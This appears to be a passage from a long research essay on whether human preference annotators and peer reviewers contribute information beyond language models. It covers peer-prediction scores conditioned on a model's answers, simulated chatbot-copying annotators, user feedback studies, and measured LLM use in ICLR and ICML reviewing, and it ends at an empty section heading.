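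In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues compared their best reward model with one from the Skywork project, whose training data openly included judgments by GPT-4. The Skywork model was ahead by no more than 2.2 points on three test sets with human answer keys, but by 10.8 to 19.2 points on three with answer keys from GPT-4. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on GPT-4's judgments had taught the Skywork model to predict them. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the two models also differed in size and in their other training data.

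If annotators delegate their labels to a language model, those labels could mislead a developer twice. The reward model could learn the language model's preferences from the training data, and a test set labelled the same way would then reward it for having them. Li and colleagues could measure how far GPT-4 favoured models trained on its output in existing benchmarks, and reduce that bias by adjusting its scores, because they had human labels for comparison. If the human annotators had copied GPT-4's choices, its bias would have looked like agreement with people.

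## Measuring what annotators add beyond a language model

A buyer can separate real agreement from copying by asking a language model the same questions the annotators answered. If the model's answers explain all the agreement between two annotators, the buyer could have got the same labels from the model. Any agreement the model's answers don't explain has another source, ideally the annotators' own reading. The valuable part of expert work is the expert signal, which is the information in an expert's judgment that a buyer couldn't get from a language model.

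Measuring what people add beyond a model is easier when the outcome is later observed. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) describes a statistical test of whether experts' predictions contain information about an outcome that no algorithm could extract from the recorded data, and applies it to emergency physicians deciding whether to hospitalise patients. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the test to college advisers, using students' later outcomes. Preference data has no later outcome to test against, because the annotators' choices are the standard.

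Peer prediction scores people on how well their answers predict one another's, so it doesn't need an answer key. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced it in 2005. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) adapted it to handle copying from a chatbot by taking the chatbot's answer into account.

### What two annotators share

Write $X_i$ and $X_j$ for two annotators' labels on the same comparison, and $Z$ for the label that a language model gives the buyer. The measure of what the annotators share beyond $Z$ is

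$$I(X_i; X_j \mid Z) = \sum_z P(z) \sum_{x_i, x_j} \bigl|\, P(x_i, x_j \mid z) - P(x_i \mid z)\,P(x_j \mid z) \,\bigr|.$$

The first term between the bars is how often the two annotators give a particular pair of labels when the model has answered $z$. The second is how often they would give that pair if their labels were unrelated. The inner sum adds the gaps between these terms over all pairs of labels, and the outer sum averages over the model's answers. This measure is called TVD conditioned mutual information, where TVD stands for total variation distance.

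Suppose two lawyers judge many pairs of legal answers, and each lawyer chooses B in 55 percent of the pairs for which the chatbot chose A.

| The lawyers' labels | How often this happens | Expected if unrelated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both B | 0.40 | 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.3025 | 0.0975 |
| Both A | 0.30 | 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025 | 0.0975 |
| First A, second B | 0.15 | 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475 | 0.0975 |
| First B, second A | 0.15 | 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475 | 0.0975 |

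The gaps add up to 0.39. The chatbot chose A every time, so its choice can't explain why both lawyers picked B on some pairs and A on others. They must have been responding to something in the answers, such as a repealed statute.

Suppose instead that the lawyers are replaced by two people who each put the question to the chatbot again and submit its answer. Each gets A 90 percent of the time, and their results are independent given $Z$. Both submit A in 81 percent of cases and both submit B in 1 percent, as the separate frequencies predict, so every gap is zero and the measure is zero. Yet the copiers agree with each other 82 percent of the time, while the lawyers agree only 70 percent of the time.

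The measure only approximates the expert signal. It counts only what two people share, so if only one of the lawyers ever notices repealed statutes, her discoveries add nothing to it. It also counts shared mistakes, such as both lawyers favouring long answers. And it compares people with the model's verdict, which may not reflect everything the buyer could learn from the model. A chatbot might choose A when asked for a preference but identify the repeal when asked whether each statute is in force.

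### Scoring each annotator

The measure describes a pair of annotators, while a buyer wants a score for each one. Zhang and colleagues get it from an algorithm that rewards agreement on the same question and subtracts agreement across different questions:

1. The buyer asks a language model to judge the comparisons and records its answers as $Z$.
2. For each comparison an annotator judged, the algorithm picks a random colleague who judged it too. It adds a point if their labels agree.
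3. It then picks another comparison that the colleague judged and for which the model gave the same answer. It subtracts a point if the annotator's label on the first comparison agrees with the colleague's label on this one.
4. It averages the results separately for each value of $Z$, then adds the averages together, weighting each by how common that value is.

When there are two options, annotators agree if they choose the same answer. On a longer scale, the algorithm learns from the data which labels agree. It counts two labels as agreeing if, for a given $Z$, they appear on the same comparison more often than their separate frequencies predict, so "slightly better" from one annotator can agree with "much better" from another.

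The lawyers in the example agree on 70 percent of the comparisons they share and 50.5 percent of the time across different comparisons with the same $Z$. Each lawyer's expected score is the difference, 0.195. This is half of 0.39, and the ratio is always one half when agreement counts as one point and disagreement as none. The copiers agree 82 percent of the time in both cases, so they score zero.

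The subtraction also identifies annotators who never read the question. If 5 percent of messages are toxic, an annotator who marks every message "not toxic" will agree with careful colleagues nearly all the time. But that annotator's labels will match theirs just as often when the labels are for different messages, so the expected score is zero.

A lawyer's score also depends on her colleagues. If 35 percent of them copy the chatbot and the copiers' labels are unrelated to hers once $Z$ is fixed, her expected score falls from 0.195 to 0.127. The copiers still score zero, so she scores higher than they do, which a raw agreement rate doesn't guarantee.

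But an annotator with unusual taste can score lower than a copier. Suppose she prefers short answers where her colleagues prefer detailed ones, and always chooses the opposite of what the second lawyer in the example would choose. Her choice on a comparison matches her colleagues' choices on that comparison less often than it matches their choices on different ones, and her expected score is −0.195. The algorithm treats annotators as interchangeable, which is a poor fit for questions of taste.

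*How Humans Help LLMs* recognizes that annotators can legitimately disagree, and proposes checking whether each annotator is consistent with herself. This is fairer to an annotator who likes short answers. However, the paper models a careless annotator as someone who flips a coin and so answers inconsistently. An annotator who copies a chatbot is as consistent as the chatbot, so the check could miss the people whom the conditioned score targets.

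### Naive cheating and blending

Zhang and colleagues call cheating naive if an annotator sometimes reports her own judgment and otherwise submits something unrelated to it, such as a chatbot's choice or a random click. Copying the chatbot on every item, or on every third item, is naive. Non-naive cheating combines her judgment and the other source in a single label. For example, an annotator might form a view, consult the chatbot, and submit A only if both chose A.

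Such a mixture can score higher than honest reporting, as in this case constructed by Zhang and colleagues, with numbers invented here. Two honest annotators both say A on 20 percent of items and both say B on 70 percent. On the other 10 percent, the first says B and the second says A. They score 0.56 on the measure. Now each annotator says A only when a chatbot also says A, and the chatbot says A on the 20 percent and B on the 10 percent where they disagreed. The second annotator therefore switches to B on that 10 percent, the two agree on every item, and their score rises to 0.64.

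The paper describes non-naive strategies as complex, impractical and closer to malice than to laziness, which seems wrong for preference annotation. An annotator who has a weak preference, reads the chatbot's opinion and gives way to it is mixing her judgment with the chatbot's, probably in good faith. The experiments on suggested labels found large shifts of this kind among people who weren't cheating. The method's guarantees for naive cheating don't cover these shifts.

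Guarding against every kind of cheating requires two strong assumptions. Once the buyer knows $Z$, a cheater's chatbot answer must contain almost no further information about the right label, and almost none about another cheater's chatbot answer. Guarding against naive cheating requires a weaker assumption: given $Z$, the answers of two people who do the work must share more information than the answers of two naive cheaters do, and more than a naive cheater's answer shares with the answer of someone who does the work.

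### Which assumptions failed

To test the assumptions, Zhang and colleagues used 10,461 comparisons of chatbot answers from a dataset published by Miranda and colleagues in 2024. Two ordinary annotators and two experts, all recruited through Prolific, judged each comparison on a five-point scale. For a related task, the team used 3,459 social media comments that crowd workers had labelled as hateful, offensive or toxic. They had each of five language models label the same items three times, so that one run could serve as $Z$ and the other two as the labels of two copiers.

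The strong assumptions failed. In the preference data, copiers shared more than the 0.05 that random answers produce, whichever two models they used. Random answers give more than zero in a finite sample because chance gaps between the bars are all positive and add up. The weaker assumption held in most cases when the buyer used the same model as the copier, but the exceptions included pairs of copiers in the preference data.

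| Model used by the buyer and both copiers | Shared by two people | Shared by two copiers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.225 | 0.256 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.267 | 0.226 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.286 | 0.235 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.284 | 0.248 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.283 | 0.245 |

GPT-4, the strongest of the five models, was the exception, because two GPT-4 copiers shared more beyond $Z$ than two people did. People also shared less when the buyer knew GPT-4's answers than when the buyer knew any other model's, perhaps because a better model predicts more of what people agree on. Five models are too few to establish a trend, but these results suggest that the method may work less well with stronger models.

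Two runs of the same model can be related even when a third run is known, because a single answer doesn't show how consistently the model gives it. Suppose a chatbot always picks A on half of all comparisons and picks at random on the other half. Among the comparisons where the buyer's run returned A, the chatbot always picks A on two thirds and picks at random on one third. Two copiers can both submit B only on the random third, so their labels are related, and the measure for these comparisons is 0.22 instead of zero. A buyer could reduce this by asking the chatbot many times and grouping comparisons by how often it picks A. Zhang and colleagues used only one answer per comparison, so it is unknown how much this would help.

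The results are more encouraging when a copier is paired with a person. Before conditioning, GPT-4's labels had more in common with human labels than two experts' labels had with each other, so a simple correlation would have ranked GPT-4 above an expert. After conditioning on a separate GPT-4 run, the two experts' labels had significantly more in common than GPT-4's and a person's did. This is direct evidence from preference data that the experts' agreement contained something GPT-4's verdicts didn't.

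Copiers score badly when they are rare, because the algorithm mostly pairs them with honest colleagues. If half the workforce copies GPT-4, every annotator has as many copying colleagues as honest ones, and the table implies that copiers would score slightly higher than honest annotators on average. The share at which copiers begin to outscore honest annotators is below half and depends on how much a copier shares with an honest annotator.

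### The test with simulated cheaters

No public dataset records which annotators cheated, so Zhang and colleagues simulated cheating. They treated the original labels as honest work and replaced some of the annotators with three kinds of cheater. The first submitted a language model's label every time, and the second picked labels at random, in proportion to how common each one was. The third submitted the dataset's most common label on 90 percent of questions and guessed on the rest. Each kind made up between 0 and 20 percent of the annotators.

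The team measured success by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen original annotator scores higher than a randomly chosen cheater. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. These results are for the preference data, with the cheaters and the buyer both using GPT-4 in separate runs. A tenth of the trials scored at or below the value in the last column.

| Method | What earns a high score | Average AUC | Lowest-tenth AUC |
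|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Matching colleagues | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Unconditioned score | Matching colleagues more on the same question than on different ones | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Agreement against the model | Matching colleagues on a label that differs from the model's | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Expectation-maximization | Matching the "true" labels that an algorithm estimates from everyone's answers | 0.68 | 0.41 |
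| Conditioned score | Matching colleagues in ways the model's answer doesn't explain | 0.85 | 0.77 |

The conditioned score's average of 0.85 is a clear improvement, and its result in the last column is more impressive. Each of the other methods ranked cheaters above the original annotators more often than not in at least a tenth of its trials. The conditioned score rarely came close to doing so.

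However, the conditioned score's advantage over expectation-maximization on preference data depended on the cheaters using GPT-4. When they used GPT-3.5, expectation-maximization had an average AUC of 0.96 and the conditioned score 0.91. Expectation-maximization was also ahead for Phi (0.97 against 0.93) and marginally for Mistral (0.94 against 0.93), and the two tied at 0.92 for Gemma. Weaker models probably disagree with people often enough to be identified as poor annotators, whereas GPT-4's labels are harder to distinguish from people's. On the social media comments with GPT-4 cheaters, the conditioned score had an AUC of 0.85 to 0.94, only one or two points above the unconditioned version.

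Cheaters are in some respects easier to detect in the simulation than in real life, because every language-model cheater copied on every question and none blended the model's view with their own. The original annotators may also have included real cheaters, since Prolific workers were already using chatbots for other tasks in 2023. Zhang and colleagues suggest this as one reason why some original annotators scored below the average cheater. Other low scorers may have had harder comparisons. If any of the supposedly honest annotators were undetected copiers, the true AUC could be higher than the reported one.

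In nearly all the tests, running the model on half of the questions was enough to beat the unconditioned score, and sometimes a fifth was enough. But the buyer needs a model close to the one the cheaters use. If the buyer isn't sure which model that is, Zhang and colleagues suggest computing the score once for each candidate model and keeping the lowest result. An honest annotator should score well every time, while a copier should score badly when the buyer conditions on the model they copied from. This worked when cheaters chose between two models and the buyer had both. A buyer in 2026 has to consider many more chatbots, each with several versions and settings, and a cheater's prompt can also change the answer.

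Copying would be less of a problem for the older methods if every cheater used a different model, because the copied labels would agree less with one another and look like ordinary errors. This becomes less true as models improve, because two chatbots that are both close to the majority view will agree with each other and with most people.

No known study has repeated the test with models from 2026. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) also uses peer prediction, but to score language models' answers instead of annotators' labels. One model tries to predict a second model's answer using a third model's answer, and the score depends on how much the third model's answer improves the prediction.

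Stronger models could make copiers easier or harder to distinguish from honest annotators. If a model gives the same answer every time, the buyer can learn exactly what its copiers submitted from a single query, and copiers share nothing beyond $Z$. But if a model predicts human choices very well, honest annotators also share little beyond $Z$, and their scores fall towards the copiers'. Zhang and colleagues also warn that if models become much better than people at a task, what people still share beyond $Z$ may be mainly their common mistakes. In the contract case, a current model might find the repeal while two hurried lawyers both miss it, and the algorithm would reward the lawyers for agreeing on A.

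A developer could settle part of this by having experts label a few thousand comparisons under supervision, without access to a chatbot, and computing the measure against several current models. The result would show how much of the experts' agreement those models' verdicts don't explain, and which subjects that unexplained agreement comes from.

### Extending the measure to justifications

In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, most of the researchers who noticed language-model use went by writing style, which doesn't show whose reasons a text gives. Zhang and colleagues tried to compare the judgments in texts while ignoring the wording. They used 500 conference papers with three human reviews each, so this is evidence from a related task. GPT-4 converted every review into 19 numbers, one per topic, such as novelty or experiment design. A topic got 1 for praise, −1 for criticism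 and 0 if the reviewer didn't mention it. The team then removed from each review's numbers whatever they had in common with those of a machine-written review of the same paper, and compared what was left.

In the contract case, the method would remove the praise for A's clear structure, which a chatbot would also supply, and keep the lawyers' criticism of the repealed statute. Little would remain of a justification taken from a chatbot. In the test with reviews, the method separated simulated cheaters from the original reviewers better than comparing whole reviews did, and it was steadier than penalising reviews that resembled the machine's. The theoretical guarantees don't extend to this version, and the 19 topics were a rough choice. A fixed list could also miss what experts add, because a lawyer's most useful remark may be about a topic that isn't on it.

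### Whether users notice what models miss

The conditioned measure shows that people share information beyond a model's verdict, but not whether that information makes answers better. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) studied that question in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, using comments that users make during a conversation, such as "No, I said Tuesday." Like a good justification, such a comment can point out a specific fault, but it isn't preference annotation, and users have an advantage over annotators because they know what they wanted.

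The team first planted errors in good answers from OpenAI's o3 to 500 difficult prompts, mostly about code and mathematics. Gemini 3 Flash made four faulty versions of each answer by reversing cause and effect, deleting a crucial detail, swapping one name or number for another, or inverting a piece of logic. It also wrote a short user-style comment on how to fix each of the 2,000 faulty answers. For a more realistic test, the team extracted 1,000 critical comments from real conversations, after using a model to filter out those that reflected only one user's taste.

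Two models, Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B, revised every answer twice, once with the comment and once without. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged whether each revision had resolved the problem. It also compared the two revisions directly, without seeing the comment. The last column is limited to cases where only the revision made with the comment had resolved the problem, so the judge should always have preferred that revision.

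| Faulty answers and revising model | Resolved without feedback | Resolved with feedback | Judge preferred the resolved version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% of 205 |
| Planted errors, Qwen3-8B | 49.2% | 80.8% | 80.8% of 574 |
| Real conversations, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34.0% of 215 |
| Real conversations, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54.0% of 274 |

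(For Qwen3-8B on planted errors, the paper's text gives 42.7 and 77.9 percent instead of the figures in its table. The gain is large either way.)

The gains from feedback are less surprising than they look, because in the main test with planted errors the comment told the model what the fix was. When the comment said only that the answer was wrong, Gemini's rate rose by about three points. The comments on planted errors also came from a language model that knew where the error was, so that half of the study measures the value of knowing the answer, whether a person or a model knows it. Only the real conversations test whether people supply something models lack.

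The judge's mistakes suggest that models have trouble recognising improvements they couldn't have made themselves. To test this, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash judge Qwen's revisions in cases where only the revision with feedback had resolved the planted error. Gemini chose correctly 87.7 percent of the time when it had fixed the same error without feedback, and 72.2 percent of the time when it had needed feedback to fix it.

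Even so, "can not detect" in the title is too strong. Without feedback, Gemini resolved most of the problems in both kinds of data. When an AI judge compared the original answers with the faulty versions, where the planted error was the only real difference, it preferred the original at least 96.6 percent of the time, so it could detect the errors. It failed more often when the two revisions also differed in other ways. The team found that revisions without feedback tended to make more changes to style, and the judge seems to have given polish more weight than correctness.

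The evidence from real conversations is also weaker than the evidence from planted errors. The team compared the decisions about which revisions had resolved the problem with human annotators' judgments. Agreement was good on planted errors, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, but only 0.24 on real conversations, based on 63 usable cases. So in some of the 215 cases where the judge was supposed to prefer the revision with feedback, that revision may not have fixed the problem. The team did not check the direct comparisons against human judgments, because people found the long, specialised answers too hard to compare.

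Don-Yehiya and colleagues speculate that feedback contains information that isn't in the models' weights, so models couldn't acquire it by training on one another's output. Their results fit this explanation, but a judge that overvalues style would produce much the same pattern. In a cleaner test, experts would rate the revisions without knowing which ones used feedback.

If an AI judge does undervalue corrections that models can't make themselves, it is a poor measure of what people contribute, and the scores in the *HelpSteer3* experiments may have understated the benefit of human-written feedback. A developer who used such a judge to decide whether expert annotators were worth their cost could conclude that they added nothing in the very cases where they had noticed what the model missed.

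## What happens when experts hand over their reviews

In the contract case, the lawyer's review provides expert signal if she notices the repeal and a language model doesn't. If she submits the model's paragraph as her own, the buyer never learns of the repeal.

This loss is hard to see because a general justification fits almost any pair of answers. One rough test is to ask whether the justification would also fit another pair of legal answers. "A relies on a repealed statute" would usually be false there, while "A is well organised and addresses the main risks" would probably still sound right. A justification that fits only its own pair doesn't prove expertise, since a model can cite clause numbers and still miss the fact that decides the case. The conditioned measure of Zhang and colleagues estimates how much annotators share beyond a model's verdicts, but it can't identify what one expert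 noticed in one item.

Scientific peer review is the best-documented case of experts giving scores with written reasons. Several researchers score each paper and explain their scores before a conference decides whether to accept it. The peer reviewer corresponds to the annotator, the score to the preference label, and the written review to the justification. An area chair, who oversees the reviewers and recommends a decision, does roughly what a reviewer does in an annotation project. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) publishes its reviews, including those of rejected papers, so outsiders can study them. Because peer review is a related task, it provides only indirect evidence about preference data.

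Handing over a review to a language model could remove specific criticisms, make opinions more uniform or shift the scores. Researchers have measured some of these effects directly and inferred the others.

### How many reviews involve a language model

In *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) estimated the machine-written share of a set of reviews without classifying individual reviews. They had a language model write reviews from the conferences' own instructions, then compared how often adjectives appeared in those reviews and in human reviews from before ChatGPT. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "commendable" appears in 0.1 percent of human sentences and 2.1 percent of machine-written ones. If it appears in 0.3 percent of the sentences in new reviews, a machine-written share of 10 percent would explain the increase.

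The actual method uses all the non-technical adjectives at once. Write $P(x_i)$ for the probability of the adjectives in sentence $i$ if a person wrote it, and $Q(x_i)$ for their probability if a model did. The estimate is the share $\alpha$ that makes this sum as large as possible:

$$\sum_i \log\bigl((1-\alpha)\,P(x_i) + \alpha\,Q(x_i)\bigr).$$

Liang and colleagues estimated that language models wrote or substantially changed 6.5 to 16.9 percent of the review text at four AI conferences held after ChatGPT's release. They found no significant increase in such text in reviews for the Nature journals. Their estimate barely changed when ChatGPT only corrected typos and grammar, but it rose as expected when ChatGPT expanded a person's outline into a full review. The method therefore detects machine wording, and some of the reasons in that text may still be the reviewer's.

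*The AI Review Lottery* (Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) ran a commercial detector, GPTZero, on each of the 28,028 reviews at ICLR 2024. The paper subtracted GPTZero's false-positive rate on reviews from earlier years but didn't correct for the AI-assisted reviews that GPTZero missed, so its estimate of the AI-assisted share is a lower bound.

The most quoted figure for ICLR 2026 comes from a company that sells AI detection. Emi (2025) analysed more than 70,000 reviews in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*. According to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025), a similar test labelled nearly all the reviews from 2022 as fully human-written. That suggests the detector rarely flags purely human text, but not that it can tell a polished human review from a generated one.

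*Sem-Detect* (2026) shows how hard it is to tell fully AI-generated reviews from AI-refined ones. On reviews of about 600 ICLR 2026 papers, Pangram's detector labelled 24 percent as fully AI-generated and 32 percent as refined with AI. The newer detector labelled 5 percent as fully generated and 61 percent as refined. Their totals for reviews involving AI are roughly similar, at 56 and 66 percent, but their estimates of how many were entirely AI-written differ widely. Nobody knows the correct figures for these reviews. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) notes that many reviews probably combine a person's scientific judgment with a model's polishing, which a simple human-or-machine label can't represent.

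Not all of this language-model use is contamination. In *ICLR 2026 Response to LLM-Generated Papers and Reviews*, ICLR restated its rule that reviewers who use a language model must disclose it and take responsibility for the output. Pangram's figure doesn't separate disclosed use from undisclosed use.

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studied two policies that another large conference, ICML, applied to its reviewers in 2026. One banned language models, and the other allowed them for understanding papers and polishing text but not for assessing a paper or drafting the review. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 14.8 percent of reviewers under the second policy said that they had asked a model to identify a paper's strengths or weaknesses, which is close to delegating the judgment. The 1,486 respondents were volunteers and included some area chairs,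 and the survey excluded people whom ICML had already caught breaking the rules.

| Conference | What the study counted | Share | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2024 | Sentences that a model wrote or substantially changed | 10.6% | Liang and colleagues |
| ICLR 2024 | Reviews written with AI assistance | At least 15.8% | Russo Latona and colleagues |
| ICLR 2026 | Fully AI-generated reviews | 21% | Emi |
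| ICLR 2026, sample | Fully AI-generated reviews | 5% | *Sem-Detect* |
| ICML 2026, AI banned | Reviewers who admitted using a model | 22.5% | Kim and colleagues |
| ICML 2026, limited use allowed | Reviewers who admitted a forbidden use | 36.5% | Kim and colleagues |

These rows are evidence that expertise alone doesn't keep people from using a model, though they count different things and so don't form a trend. Many ICML reviewers who admitted to inappropriate or doubtful use blamed their workload or were unsure what was allowed.

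Liang and colleagues found more machine-written text in reviews submitted within three days of the deadline and in reviews whose writers reported low confidence. If experts turn to a model mainly when they know little about a paper, the reviews they hand over would have contained less expert knowledge even if they had written them themselves. The same could be true when an annotator who is a contract lawyer receives a question about tax.

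### Fewer specific criticisms

There is little direct evidence for this loss. Reviews that contained "et al.", a sign that the reviewer had cited other research, had a lower estimated share of machine-written text. Citing earlier work is one way experts add something specific. But Liang and colleagues point out that the reviewers who used ChatGPT might have cited less even without it.

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, had AI agents review 60 ICLR 2026 papers without human help. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7 percent of the papers, and GPT-5.1 repeated one stock phrase in its reviews of 13.3 percent. The most common phrases in the actual ICLR reviews appeared for less than 1 percent. A question like "how sensitive is the method" may be worth asking, but it would fit a review of another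 paper equally well. An expert who starts from such a review could still add her own criticisms, so these results apply most directly to reviewers who hand over the whole review.

A model can make reviews more specific when it comments on what a person has already written. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at ICLR 2025, where reviewers submitted 44,831 reviews. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet read about half of these after submission and commented on vague criticisms, misunderstandings and unprofessional remarks. Reviewers were free to ignore the comments. Of the reviewers who received comments, 26.6 percent revised their reviews, compared with 9.4 percent in the control group.

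Two researchers then compared the old and new versions of 100 revised reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the new version 89 percent of the time. Thakkar and colleagues had chosen reviews whose writers adopted most of the suggestions, so this figure applies to reviewers who act on the advice.

In two of the published revisions, the review became more specific, but only one reviewer added more expert knowledge. That reviewer had objected that some theorems needed a strong assumption and, when the system asked why this mattered, cited earlier work that manages without it. The other reviewer had complained that a paper tested only one kind of visual task. The system drafted two questions for the paper's authors, and the reviewer pasted them in word for word. The system's designers had not intended it to suggest new ideas, and a reader comparing the finished texts could not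 tell the two cases apart.

At ICML, 76.2 percent of the reviewers who used a model and answered the question said it had improved their reviews, but area chairs saw much less improvement. Among papers that ICML randomly assigned to one of the two policies, area chairs rated reviews only 0.08 points higher under the permissive policy, on a standardised scale from −2.5 to 2.5. Kim and colleagues found that adjusting for review length halved this difference. Area chairs may also reward text that merely looks thorough, so their ratings can't show whether the reviews contained more useful criticism.

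None of these studies measured which criticisms experts would have made on their own but left out after consulting a model. The idea that experts leave out such criticisms is an inference from generic machine-written reviews and from the experiments in which suggestions changed annotators' labels.

### More uniform opinions

Researchers have found that the text of reviews is more uniform where more of it is machine-written. Liang and colleagues compared the review of each paper that was closest to the average of all its reviews with the one farthest from it, and found that the closest reviews had a higher estimated share of machine-written text. Baumann and colleagues compared reviews of different papers at ICLR 2026 and found that those Pangram had labelled fully AI-generated were more alike than the rest. Their average similarity was 0.486, against 0.467 for the other reviews, on a measure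 that reaches 1 for texts with identical content and style. The gap is only about 0.3 standard deviations, but the comparison group included AI-assisted reviews, which may have narrowed it.

The gap was much larger when agents wrote the reviews. Human reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.811, while the agents' reviews averaged 0.882, a difference of about 1.5 standard deviations. The difference grew to 1.9 standard deviations when Baumann and colleagues compared only the sections on weaknesses and questions, so standard phrases in the summaries can't explain it. The measure responds to style as well as content, and the same would be true if it were applied to the similar summaries that crowd workers produced with ChatGPT.

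The AI reviewers' scores also correlated more strongly with one another (0.49) than with human scores (0.15). People often disagree about papers too, so the lower figure doesn't prove that the AI scores are bad. It does suggest that a second AI reviewer adds less new information than a person would.

There is measured evidence that reviews written entirely by a model have more uniform text and more similar scores. The claim that experts' opinions also converge when they use a model for only part of the work is an inference. A reviewer who asks a model to summarise the paper and then writes her own criticism might stay as independent as before, or she might notice only the problems that are visible in the summary.

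### Shifted scores

Russo Latona and colleagues compared AI-assisted and human reviews of the same ICLR 2024 papers, so paper quality couldn't explain any difference in scores. On a scale of 1 to 10, the AI-assisted scores were 0.14 points higher on average. When an AI-assisted score and a human score for the same paper differed, the AI-assisted score was higher 53.4 percent of the time.

To find out whether AI-assisted reviews affected decisions, researchers paired papers that had one AI-assisted review with papers that had none. The two papers in a pair covered similar topics and had identical scores from all but one reviewer. For example, both might have human scores of 5 and 6, while the third review was AI-assisted for one paper and human for the other. The acceptance rate was 3.1 percentage points higher for papers with an AI-assisted review. For borderline papers, whose shared scores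 averaged between 5 and 6, it was 4.9 points higher.

This design accounts for differences between papers but not between reviewers. A reviewer who is short of time may use a model and also score generously to avoid an argument with the authors. Some of the effect could therefore come from which reviewers choose to use a model, not from the model itself.

The ICML trial avoids that problem by randomising. Among the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy, the organisers switched a random tenth to reviewers who were not allowed to use a model. Papers under the ban had an average score of 3.31 on a six-point scale and an acceptance rate of 27.0 percent, compared with 3.32 and 26.5 percent under the permissive policy. A second comparison used 940 papers that each had reviewers randomly assigned to both policies, and the two groups' scores differed by 0.002 points.

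The trial tested the policies, not the use of models, so its results don't establish that model use leaves scores unchanged. Many reviewers under the ban used a model anyway. In a sample of reviews, Pangram's detector labelled 59 percent as human-written for the papers switched to the ban and 37 percent for the others, so the policy changed how roughly 22 in every 100 reviews were written. If AI involvement raised the score in each of those reviews by the 0.14 points found at ICLR, the average would rise by about 0.03, and by less on ICML's shorter scale. A trial of this size can't reliably distinguish such a small change from zero, so the two studies are compatible.

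Models can also change individual scores without changing the average, by raising some papers' scores and lowering others' by the same amount, so that the wrong papers benefit. One ICML respondent admitted to perhaps having been "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment". In preference data, each side would still get the usual number of votes, but some of those votes would be on the wrong pairs.

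Baumann and colleagues tried to measure how informative the scores are by using them to predict acceptance for 8,015 ICLR 2026 papers that had both human and AI reviews. An accepted paper had a higher average human score than a rejected one about 82 percent of the time, and a higher AI score about 71 percent of the time. The comparison gives the human scores an advantage because papers had about four reviews each and only a fifth of all reviews were AI-generated, so the human average usually combined more opinions. The area chairs had also seen the scores before they recommended decisions, so acceptance is a poor independent test of which scores were right.

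### How close models come to experts

Replacing an expert with a model loses less when the model is as good as the expert. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six models on 1,000 items from finance, law and biomedicine. They gave the models the written guidelines for each task and compared their answers with labels that human experts had agreed on. Among the four models without built-in reasoning, the best average accuracy was 68.9 percent. Prompting these four to think step by step lowered the average for each of them, and the two reasoning models did only slightly better in most comparisons.

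The results differed sharply even within law. When they answered directly, the four models without built-in reasoning scored between 83.5 and 86.5 percent on CUAD, a dataset about contracts, but between 43 and 47 percent on FoDS, which concerns court decisions. A buyer therefore can't assume that a model that does well on one legal task could replace the lawyer on another.

Tseng and colleagues reported a notable gap between models and experts, but their figures probably overstate it. The answer key was a consensus, and an expert working alone would also have disagreed with it sometimes, though the study didn't measure how often. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

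A newer study in education supports the conclusion that experts still add something. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a codebook, or set of labelling rules, that two experts had spent six months writing for transcripts of tutoring sessions. Language models that followed the finished codebook matched the experts' labels 57.8 percent of the time. The researchers then went back to an early version of the codebook and had six models use it to label new material. Experts labelled cases on which the models disagreed and explained their reasons, and a language model used these explanations to revise the rules. Accuracy with the revised rules was 64.9 percent, higher than with the finished codebook.

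By contrast, two automatic methods that revised the rules without expert labels did worse than the early codebook. This is some of the best evidence that experts' written reasons can contain information that models don't generate on their own. If the experts had asked a chatbot to explain the difficult cases, the revision would have relied on much the same guesswork as the automatic methods. However, part of what the experts supplied was a convention about where one category ends and another begins, which nobody outside the project could have known, however skilled they were.

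In peer review, models may already do better than many experts at finding technical errors. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a planted flaw, while GPT-4 could identify certain flaws. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a pilot at the AAAI-26 conference, which openly provided AI reviews alongside human ones. In 5,834 survey responses, authors, reviewers and chairs preferred the AI reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy. The main weaknesses of the AI reviews were misread equations and tables, excessive length and difficulty in judging which problems mattered most.

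That last weakness matters for preference labels because an annotator has to weigh the faults she finds. A model might list the repealed statute sixth among eight concerns about answer A and still choose A for its structure. The lawyer would then contribute her expert judgment that the repeal outweighs everything else. A buyer who checked only whether the model had mentioned the repeal would wrongly conclude that the lawyer had added nothing.

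### Differences between peer review and preference annotation

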